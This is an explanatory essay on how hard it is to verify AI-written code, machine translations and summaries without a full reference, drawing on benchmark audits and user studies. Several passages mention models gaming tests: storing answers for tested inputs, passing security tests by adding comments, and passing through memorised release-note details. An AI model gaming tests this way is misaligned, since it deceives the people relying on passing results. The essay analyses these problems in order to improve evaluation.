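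Suppose someone asks an AI model for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and the model writes one that returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. Tests for 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2028 all pass. But a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function is wrong for 1900 and 2100. The person wanted a function that works for every year, but the tests covered only four.

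### How much a passing suite shows

Suppose a fault produces the wrong output on a fraction *q* of all inputs, and a tester picks *n* inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *q*, so the whole suite misses it with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Software with that fault would fail about a thousand times a day if it handled a million inputs daily. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching it needs about 3,000 tests. The leap-year fault affects 3 years in every 400, and 100 randomly chosen years would miss it about 47% of the time.

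Programmers rarely choose test inputs at random, and choosing them deliberately can make the tests much better. Anyone who knows the calendar rule will test 1900 and catch the fault at once. But a programmer who has forgotten the rule will write code with the fault and won't think to test 1900.

AI agents that test their own code have a similar problem. *DualGauge* (2025) audits 60 failures, half of them by coding agents. Agents without reference tests wrote their own, and they had no reason to revise an incomplete defence against attack if it passed those tests. Bhati's *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites research in which many agent-written tests only observed what the code did, without asserting what it should do.

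Random inputs can also be of the wrong kind. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of relu, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the tests used only random negative numbers, a program that always returned zero would pass them all. The paper also found that KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests were not thorough enough.

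The formula also assumes that nobody has adjusted the code to fit the tests. But programmers and AI agents usually run the tests, fix whatever fails and repeat until everything passes. This removes the faults that the tests reveal and may leave all the others. For example, a program could store the right answers for 100 tested inputs and return zero for everything else. Its chance of passing would be almost zero under the formula, because it is wrong on almost every input, yet it passes every time. Some models cheat like this on purpose, but honest fixes can also fit the tested cases too closely.

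### A faulty patch that passed

Hiding the tests from whoever writes the code prevents that kind of adjustment. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of coding tasks, works this way. In each task, an AI agent receives a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code at the time, and has to write a *patch*, a change to the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should still pass after the change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presents a selection of 500 of the tasks, says of a pass on the first set that "this means the edit solves the issue".

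One task concerns seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points, and a user had asked for it to handle missing data. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a patch by an IBM agent that passed the hidden tests. The patch removes missing values from the lists of *x* and *y* values separately, then stops with an error if the lists differ in length.

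The original test covered only points that lacked both values. Suppose there are five points on the line *y* = 2*x*, from (1, 2) to (5, 10):

| Missing values | *x* values left | *y* values left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* of the third point | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | Right line |
| *x* of the third point | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Error |
| *x* of the second point, *y* of the fourth | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 10 | Wrong line |

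Yu, Zhu and colleagues added a test like the second row, and the patch failed it. The third row follows from the patch's code, assuming the agent didn't change the rest of the function. This case is worse because the lists have equal lengths again, so the function fits a line to mismatched pairs without warning. The fix is to drop every point that lacks either value. A reviewer could easily miss the problem, because the explicit length check makes the patch look careful.

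### How many passing patches are wrong

Yu, Zhu and colleagues looked for such cases by having an AI model write extra tests, which they ran on the agents' patches and the project developers' fixes. When a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. They found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 28.4% of the patches that had passed the original tests in Lite (170 of 599) and 15.7% in Verified (92 of 584).

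These percentages cover only the 5–8% of tasks where the researchers found problems with the tests. The effect on overall scores was much smaller. The leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55% to 53.6%, and part of that drop came from a separate fix to the software that reads the test results.

But the researchers could also have overlooked weak tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder. They first had a model write tests for parts of the relevant code that no existing test had run. Then they had it write deliberately wrong patches that still passed everything, and add tests to catch those. They applied the result to 11,041 passing patches by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified:

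| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now failed | Passing patches overturned |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The top agent's score, the share of all 500 tasks with a passing patch, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests. Its patches had passed the original tests on 394 tasks, but 83 of those patches failed the stronger ones. Its patches for the other 106 tasks had failed the original tests. If all 106 were really wrong, the original tests missed 83 of 189 wrong patches, or about 44%.

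The new tests for 53 tasks were too strict at first because they required details of the developers' own fix that another correct patch might not share. The researchers corrected these tests, but if we exclude those tasks in case the corrections were inadequate, the overturned share falls from 19.8% to 15.2%.

The team also examined 100 of the overturned patches by hand. It classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but overlooked others. The rest included 7 mix-ups between types of data, 6 errors at the limits of an allowed range and one off-by-one error.

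One fault appeared in 25 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The 25 patches skip this step, so they fail if someone has set the password to a number such as 12345 without quotation marks. The original test used only the password "secret". An administrator could easily make that mistake, and the developers guarded against it, even though a number is arguably the wrong kind of input.

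In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025), Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues at Oracle give similar examples from Java. In one task, a library was supposed to turn text such as "4.5" into a decimal number and text without a decimal point into a whole number. The relevant tests tried only "4.5", so a patch that turned everything into a decimal passed. They conclude that when techniques that do well on benchmarks are used on real software, a person still needs to correct the results.

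Both teams that strengthened SWE-bench used the developers' fix as a reference, which someone with a new problem doesn't have. Their work suggests why the original tests were weak. As Yu, Cao and colleagues point out, developers wrote them to check one particular change, which they could also read and discuss. They weren't trying to distinguish every possible correct solution from every incorrect one. The tests for the harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a successor to the benchmark, had the same weakness. On a sample of 150 tasks, stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16 percentage points on average.

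### What maintainers would accept

A good patch also needs qualities that tests rarely cover, such as readability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. In its March 2026 study, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging them. The pull requests came from five models and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

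Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so they also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR scaled the models' merge rates to this baseline, so a merge rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the models' average merge rate was 24 percentage points below their average score on the automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed.

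Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs of their own. Some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches failed at the main task. The later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

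Some of the rejections were about style, so the 24-point gap overstates the problem for someone who only wants code that does what they asked. But style matters to anyone who has to maintain the code for years, and the tests hardly measure it. A maintainer's verdict is not a full check either, as the 68% baseline shows. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 717 pull requests by AI agents, likewise concludes that whether people merged a change is not enough to judge the agent's work.

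METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after review. Better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old patches written by humans. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger models have come out since.

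### Security holes in working code

The formula for random tests assumes that users trigger faults only by chance, but attackers search for inputs that trigger them. An attacker who finds a fault that affects one input in a billion can exploit it every time, even if it never affects an honest user.

For example, a program that unpacks archives of documents into a folder can handle every ordinary archive correctly, and so pass every test that uses one, but still have a serious security flaw. Someone can build an archive with file names that make the program write outside the folder, perhaps over its own settings.

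In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents leave holes of this kind. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the flawed code and asked agents to rewrite it. For each vulnerability they removed three different amounts of code, from a single function to a large part of the project, which made 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Some hidden tests then checked whether the software worked, and others attacked it while it was running.

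Six leading agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best result for code that both worked and withstood the attacks, at 25.1% of the tasks. So for each of the six agents, at least 65% of the working programs had a security hole. The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on a policy nobody had stated. The flaw in Moltbook, whose database had no rules about who could read which rows, seems to have been of this kind.

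These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary code, because the researchers picked places where human developers had already made a serious mistake, and favoured complicated ones. The original human code had failed the security tests in every case, so the agents did better than the human developers. But code that passed had withstood only the attacks the researchers tried, and might have other vulnerabilities.

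Even the security tests needed checking. The researchers took most of their cases from an existing collection, and found that many of its tests checked a program's text rather than its behaviour. An agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what the program does. Five security experts helped write new tests. To check these, the team pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and made sure the tests still rejected it.

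Other studies also find that working code is often insecure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the agent that solved the most tasks wrote working code for 57% of them, but 79.3% of those solutions were insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that attacks succeeded on around half of the working programs in a benchmark called BaxBench. It also describes a user study by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

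### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject code that does what was asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the instructions, which made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

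In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. For example, one task was to improve the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. A patch that improved the diagrams but used another name failed before the tests examined its output.

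In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had requested. A task for sympy, a mathematics library, described one problem with a function that finds roots. The tests came from a pull request that had fixed three problems, so a model that fixed only the one described still failed.

Like the UTBoost figures, the 59.4% has a narrow denominator. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and bad tests are one reason a model fails. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests. The sample covered 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one of them.

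The tests in SWE-bench Verified therefore accepted many wrong patches and also made some tasks nearly impossible to pass. These errors may partly cancel out in an overall score, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide about a single patch. Wrongly accepted patches are also harder to discover. A programmer usually investigates a failed test and may find that the test was at fault, but nobody has a reason to investigate when a wrong patch passes.

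Some models passed even the unfair tests, which was also misleading. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a detail that the tests required but the instructions left out. It had apparently learned this detail from the release notes for a later version of the software, so passing was partly evidence of what the model had read in training.

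OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and that a separate review by engineers found 249. Overly strict tests and missing instructions were again among the causes. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks according to the AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

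Those figures look low next to the 16-point drop that the SWE-ABS tests caused on the same benchmark, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI fully reviewed only the 286 tasks that its first filter had flagged. Part of the difference may also be that gaps in a test suite are hard to spot by reading it. SWE-ABS used a more thorough check, in which a model wrote wrong patches and tried to get them past the tests.

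### Reverts and later fixes

If so much passing code is wrong, companies that rely on AI to write their software should be having trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company, which makes business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written, and the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

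A *revert* undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, though they should have become more common if AI had filled the company's software with serious faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. This is better evidence about everyday use than any benchmark, since it comes from real software with paying customers.

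Before reverting a change, people have to notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, people trace a quarter of the faults to their source, and they undo a fifth of those changes. They will then revert 0.5% of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% but people trace only an eighth of the faults, the revert rate is still 0.5%.

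It is hard to know whether anything like this happened at the company. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. However, weaker review should have let more faults through, and if people kept noticing them at the same rate, reverts would have risen. Automated review, which expanded from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, may have caught some of them. Rapid growth can also hide a problem, because the revert rate divides reverts of last month's changes by this month's larger total.

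He and colleagues consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some harm, because reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Moltbook's night of emergency repairs, for example, might have left no reverts, because its team closed the holes by adding new rules and blocks.

A change that was meant to make software faster but doesn't may do no visible harm, so people are unlikely to undo it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which AI agents had tried to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's standard, and 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases where a comparison was possible, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they cannot show that the change achieved anything. The study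 also found that 14 of the 30 changes altered what the software did in a way that their descriptions didn't mention.

Later repairs are a somewhat better measure than reverts, because people often repair a faulty change without undoing it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched popular open-source projects for bug fixes that followed a pull request within 30 days and touched the same files. They then used an AI judge, which they had compared with human reviewers, to decide whether each fix repaired the earlier change. In the period they could compare directly, 3.68% of the AI agents' merged pull requests needed such a repair, against 2.34% of those by humans. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for the agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

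So AI-written changes needed more repairs than human-written ones, though most changes of either kind received none within a month. The data end in mid-2025, before the current generation of agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found that, on several measures, agents differed more from one another than agents as a group differed from humans, so an average across agents may not describe any particular agent.

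Evidence from whole organisations is mixed too. Bhati cites a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Heavier AI use was associated with faster software delivery but also with less stability, though a survey cannot show that AI caused either.

Many of the errors behind the SWE-ABS figures may rarely matter in practice. If a patch fails only when a password is a number, a company may never encounter the fault and could reasonably decide that finding it isn't worth the cost. That argument is much weaker for security, where an attacker may be looking for the fault, and for rare failures that do great damage. A month without repairs is little evidence that code is free of either problem.

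Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents' pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't, and found the two groups nearly identical in the information available to people when they merged the changes. The main exception was the number of commits, the separate steps in which the agent saved its work. Within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

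## Translations judged by people who do not speak the language

A good translation has *fluency*, meaning that it reads well, and *adequacy*, meaning that it says the same thing as the original. Judging adequacy requires a reference, normally the original text, and someone who can read both languages. Most people who need machine translation know only one of them.

Someone who reads a foreign news story in English translation can notice clumsy English but can't tell whether the translation changed the story's meaning. Someone who has a letter translated into a language they can't read knows what it should say, but can't judge even the translation's fluency.

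Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, a study of manuals for farm machinery, shows how small an error can be. An English manual warns people not to have the tractor's electrical supply connected while they fit the lights. The Finnish version ends with the first phrase below, and dropping the word *ei* gives the second:

| Finnish | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ei saa olla liitettynä | must not be connected |
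| saa olla liitettynä | may be connected |

Both are ordinary Finnish. A farmer who reads only Finnish would think they were clearly allowed to leave the power on, but a manager who doesn't know the language would see just two similar strings of foreign words.

Oksanen planted errors like this one on purpose, but machine translation also reverses meanings by itself. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital telling a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could speak to their doctor, meaning they should stop taking it. Google Translate rendered this in Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it.

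### Trusting what reads well

A reader who can judge only fluency may trust whatever reads well. An early pilot study, Martindale and Carpuat's *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), tested this on 89 people in the United States. Each person saw five machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation for comparison. The fourth passage was a good translation for one group, a clumsy one for another, and a fluent but misleading one for the third.

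Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. The researchers had expected misleading translations to reduce trust more, because readers would see from the human version that they had been misled. But each group saw only one example, and the researchers did not check whether people had understood the human version well enough to notice the contradiction.

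In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what people do with a faulty translation. They recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C., for a game about a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the building. Visitors received four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures matched each one.

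The second and third translations contained errors. Some visitors saw clumsy wording, such as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room". Others saw fluent mistranslations that pointed to the wrong picture. In one message the woman had seen a story come to life, but the translation read "I saw history come to life", because *historia* can mean either "story" or "history". One picture showed an illuminated storybook and the other a historical speech. A third group saw translations that changed the meaning without affecting the choice of picture.

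The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error, and the misleading translations did not measurably hurt their choices, though 36 is a small group. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the clumsy wording but not the changes of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the clumsy wording, which anyone could have spotted from the English alone. Misleading translations led people with little or no Spanish to make many more wrong choices. In the study's statistical model, such a translation cut the odds of picking the right picture to about a ninth.

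Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, so overconfidence doesn't seem to explain why they relied on the translations. Errors of any kind made no significant difference to confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language rely on translations because they don't know what else to do. They inferred this from the confidence ratings and from how visitors described their strategies, rather than asking directly. The game also offered few alternatives. Visitors had to pick a picture, and the one that fit the translation was a sensible guess even if they doubted the translation.

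Still, the conclusion fits what clinicians told Deng and colleagues in interviews. One family doctor had used Google Translate "out of sheer desperation" when no interpreter was available at six in the morning. A warning to be careful isn't much use to a doctor who suspects a mistranslation at that hour, because there may be nobody to ask. Moltbook's founder, by contrast, could have had his site tested more thoroughly if he had suspected a problem. In the museum, visitors who got misleading translations were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who didn't know Spanish.

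After each choice, the game told visitors whether they had been right. Visitors who had been misled by the translation were slightly less willing to use it again than those who had seen harmless changes of meaning (2.90 versus 3.00 on a five-point scale). Outside the game, people who follow a misleading translation may never find out that it was wrong.

### Translating it back

The most common aid for people who cannot read a translation is *back-translation*, which means having a machine translate it back into the original language. They can read the result, but any error in it could have come from either translation. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that uses back-translation to test language models, lists this as a limitation of the method.

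For the tractor manual, there are four possibilities:

| Finnish version | English that comes back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| must not (right) | must not | Correct acceptance |
| must not (right) | may | False rejection |
| may (wrong) | may | Error caught |
| may (wrong) | must not | Error missed |

The last row needs a second mistake that exactly cancels the first, which is more likely than it may seem because translation systems learn which sentences are probable. A safety manual is much more likely to forbid working on a live circuit than to allow it, so the system can repair the error when translating back into English. Translating back can also hide errors in idioms. If a system translates "tit for tat" word for word, the result may be nonsense in the other language, but translating it back word for word gives the original phrase.

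Oksanen measured how often a language model repairs errors when it translates a text back into English. The test used 5,332 errors planted in manuals in 24 languages. A small model translated the faulty text, and automatic rules looked for each error in the English. At first, 85% of the dropped negations were still visible. After Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the figure fell to 66%. For obligations weakened from "must" to "should", it fell from 94% to 30%. In one example, an Estonian sentence meaning that used oil *should* be collected came back as "must be collected".

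The training had taught the model the usual wording of English manuals, which often use "must" where other languages have a plain command. The model therefore learned to add "must" whether or not the text called for it. Its scores on standard measures of translation quality also rose, so a company that relied on them would have thought the training was improving its check, when it was actually making the check worse.

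The model had 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that larger models behave the same way. Greater size could help or hurt, because a larger model might translate more faithfully but would also be better at predicting what a manual ought to say.

Back-translation also raised false alarms. Before the extra training, the rules flagged 26% of edits that kept the meaning, such as replacing a decimal point with a comma. Some of these false alarms may come from flaws in the rules that a human reader would not have.

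### Scores, second opinions and questions

*Quality estimation* programs compare a translation with the original and predict how good the translation is. They may give a score, a verbal label or highlights on suspicious words. Unlike back-translation, this doesn't depend on a second translation. But most of these programs were trained to predict overall quality, so they can miss an error like a dropped short word, which leaves most of the sentence intact. Oksanen cites an earlier test in which even a strong program missed errors where a negation was removed or a word was replaced by its opposite.

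Training a program to look for particular errors can help a lot. Oksanen trained the same small model to read both texts and report differences, and it caught 98% of the dropped negations. But it missed every case where "Nm" (newton metres, a unit of torque) had become "N", all of which were caught by a simple rule that compared numbers and units. The trained checker also did much worse on real text than on planted errors. Of the 20 alerts Oksanen examined on genuine Finnish translations, 19 were false, mostly because Finnish expresses obligation and negation differently from English.

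People can also use a general language model to judge a translation. *M-GATE* cites research showing that such models judge inconsistently across languages, with the worst results in languages with little training text. Bilingual reviewers are also likely to be hardest to find for those languages.

Another option is to have a second system translate the same text. If the two translations differ in meaning, at least one is probably wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. If both systems misread an ambiguous word in the same way, comparing the translations won't reveal the error. A sender who can't read either translation also needs a program to compare them, or has to translate both back.

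There is little direct evidence on how well a second translation exposes errors in the first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) comes closest. It used 3,000 translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts, and scored them on how unusual the original passage was and how much the translation differed from those of other systems. Reviewing the most suspicious 20% by this score would have caught 71% of the major errors, compared with 67% for back-translation. The two methods caught mostly the same errors, and combining them raised the figure only to 72.5%. About three quarters of the passages flagged by either method had no major error. Comparison with other systems made up only 30% of the score, so the study provides little evidence on how well a second translation works by itself.

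A program can also write questions about the original and answer them twice, once from the original and once from the translation. For a sentence about the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, one question might be who declared it. If the answers differ, the reader knows which part of the translation to check. The method finds changes only in facts that the questions cover. In the version researchers have tested with users, the second set of answers came from a back-translation, so any translation error that the back-translation corrected would stay hidden.

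### Do these aids help people?

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had 52 English speakers write messages in English to be machine-translated into Czech or Estonian for web forms. They could reword their English until they were happy with the translation, and some of the time they saw a back-translation. Seeing the back-translation raised their confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers who rated the translations found no significant improvement. Overall, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14.

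Back-translation helped physicians more. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave 65 physicians who knew no Chinese a set of 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home. The physicians decided whether to give the patient Google Translate's Chinese version of each sentence, first unaided and then with either a back-translation or a label from a quality estimation program. Three bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were adequate and how dangerous the errors were.

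The main measure rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. Quality estimates raised the physicians' average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation made almost no difference (7.9 to 8.6). But back-translation was much better than quality estimates at helping physicians catch dangerous errors. When a translation about how to take two antibiotics was faulty, 94% of physicians with a back-translation refused to hand it over, compared with 53% of those with a quality estimate. For a faulty translation about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The program had labelled two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the original.

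The physicians had a lower miss rate with back-translation and a lower false rejection rate with quality estimates. They had more confidence in the quality estimates, rating them 2.6 out of 5, against 1.6 for back-translation. Back-translation still failed on some sentences. For example, only 31% of physicians using it rejected a faulty translation of advice to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that back-translation improved results overall. People in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment had fewer bad translations to catch, because the average translation already scored 4.19 out of 5. Mehandru and colleagues chose difficult sentences, and 13 of their 28 translations were inadequate. Zouhar and colleagues also measured the message people ended up with, and someone who spots a bad translation may still not know how to reword the English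 to get a better one.

A later experiment did find an overall gain. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated Covid-19 guidance was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were good enough and half were not. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids:

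| Aid | Bad translations accepted (miss rate) | Good translations rejected (false rejection rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 26.7% |
| Highlights on suspected errors | 45.4% | 24.7% |
| Language model's explanation | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| Back-translation | 37.8% | 19.5% |
| Questions answered from both texts | 31.3% | 15.2% |

Even without help, people accepted good translations more often than bad ones, probably because Spanish and English share many words. They would presumably have done worse with Chinese. The highlights, which appeared on the Spanish text, helped least, and one participant complained that they were useless without knowing what the marked words meant. Explanations from a language model exposed many bad translations but also led people to change more right answers to wrong ones than any other aid did.

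The question tables did best, although their lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. Even with them, people accepted almost a third of the bad translations. Most of those contained errors that the researchers had planted, and real errors might be easier or harder to spot.

### Errors in hospital instructions

How much a high miss rate matters depends on how many errors there are to miss. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested a Microsoft translation system on 34 sets of instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families. They divided the text into 148 sections, and professional translators scored each one without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair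 it or harm the patient:

| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one translation, a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery became a warning about "changes in poetry". In another, a feeding tube became a "test tube". A patient might notice these errors, but a doctor who speaks only English would not. A doctor who has used the system in Spanish for a year without trouble has also learned very little about how it performs in Somali.

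Newer tools seem to do better. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found five potentially harmful errors in total from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, and none from ChatGPT-4. But each tool produced only 12 translations, four in each language. If a fifth of ChatGPT-4's translations contained a harmful error, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 12 did. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, describes a larger comparison from 2025. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated more than 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%.

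These studies tested older systems. Wu, Mackey and colleagues used the versions available in September 2024, and today's models are far more capable and probably make fewer errors, at least in widely spoken languages. Even the older system that Martos and colleagues tested matched professional translators on serious errors in Spanish.

A lower error rate means less harm in total, but it also means that a larger share of the translations a checker rejects are good ones. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 2% of Google Translate's Spanish sentences risked significant harm to patients. Suppose a doctor checks 1,000 sentences with that error rate, using back-translation as successfully as the people in Ki and colleagues' experiment. The doctor would catch about 12 of the 20 harmful sentences and reject 191 good ones. About 94% of the rejections would be mistaken, so the doctor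 might well stop checking.

Even when errors are rare, the chance that a document contains one also grows with its length. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of a harmful error, a 20-sentence sheet has a 33% chance of containing at least one. Martos and colleagues found serious errors in 7% of the machine-translated Spanish sections, but in 24% of the complete sets of instructions (8 of 34).

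A bilingual professional can check a translation much more thoroughly, and US rules require human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential. But professional translation often takes several days, and by then the patient has gone home. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. For many of the others, the realistic alternative to an imperfect translation is English instructions they can't read.

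Some of the clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed check the patient's understanding instead of the text, by asking the patient to repeat the plan in their own words. If the patient answers that they will keep taking the kidney medicine, the doctor can catch the error without being able to read Chinese. But if the same system translates the answer, the system could change it back into what the doctor expects to hear.

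## Summaries checked against memory

People read a summary to avoid reading the source. To check the summary fully, someone has to confirm that the source supports every statement and look for anything important that was left out. Finding omissions requires reading the whole source, so a full check takes the time that people hoped to save.

In practice, people who attended a meeting or once read a document check a summary of it against what they remember. That gives them a reference, which someone judging a translation from a language they can't read doesn't have. But their memory has gaps, and they can't easily tell where.

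### What memory can catch

Suppose five colleagues spend an hour discussing the launch of an app, and an AI model writes a summary with five errors:

| Kind of error | In the meeting | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The group chose 1 March for the launch | "Launch on 1 February" |
| Omission | Someone mentioned that the licence for the maps ends in April | Nothing |
| Shift of emphasis | The group spent 40 minutes on security and five on the logo | A sentence on security and a paragraph on the logo |
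| Claim made too general | Two of eight testers found the app slow on old phones | "Testers found the app slow" |
| Plausible addition | Tom agreed to revise the budget | "Tom will send the revised budget by Friday" |

Someone who was there will probably catch the wrong date, since the date was the main decision and the summary contradicts it. The missing licence is harder to catch, because the summary will match their memory if they have forgotten it too. They may not notice the shift in emphasis towards the logo either, because every sentence about it is true. They may remember that testers complained about speed, but not how many did.

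Tom's deadline raises another difficulty, because people forget things and not remembering a deadline is only weak evidence that nobody set one. A reader who rejected every statement they didn't remember would reject many true ones, since people use summaries partly to remind themselves of what they have forgotten.

### Judging summaries of whole books

Researchers who build summarisation systems have often skipped the full check as well. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of those summaries. Most of the others asked people to judge each summary as a whole.

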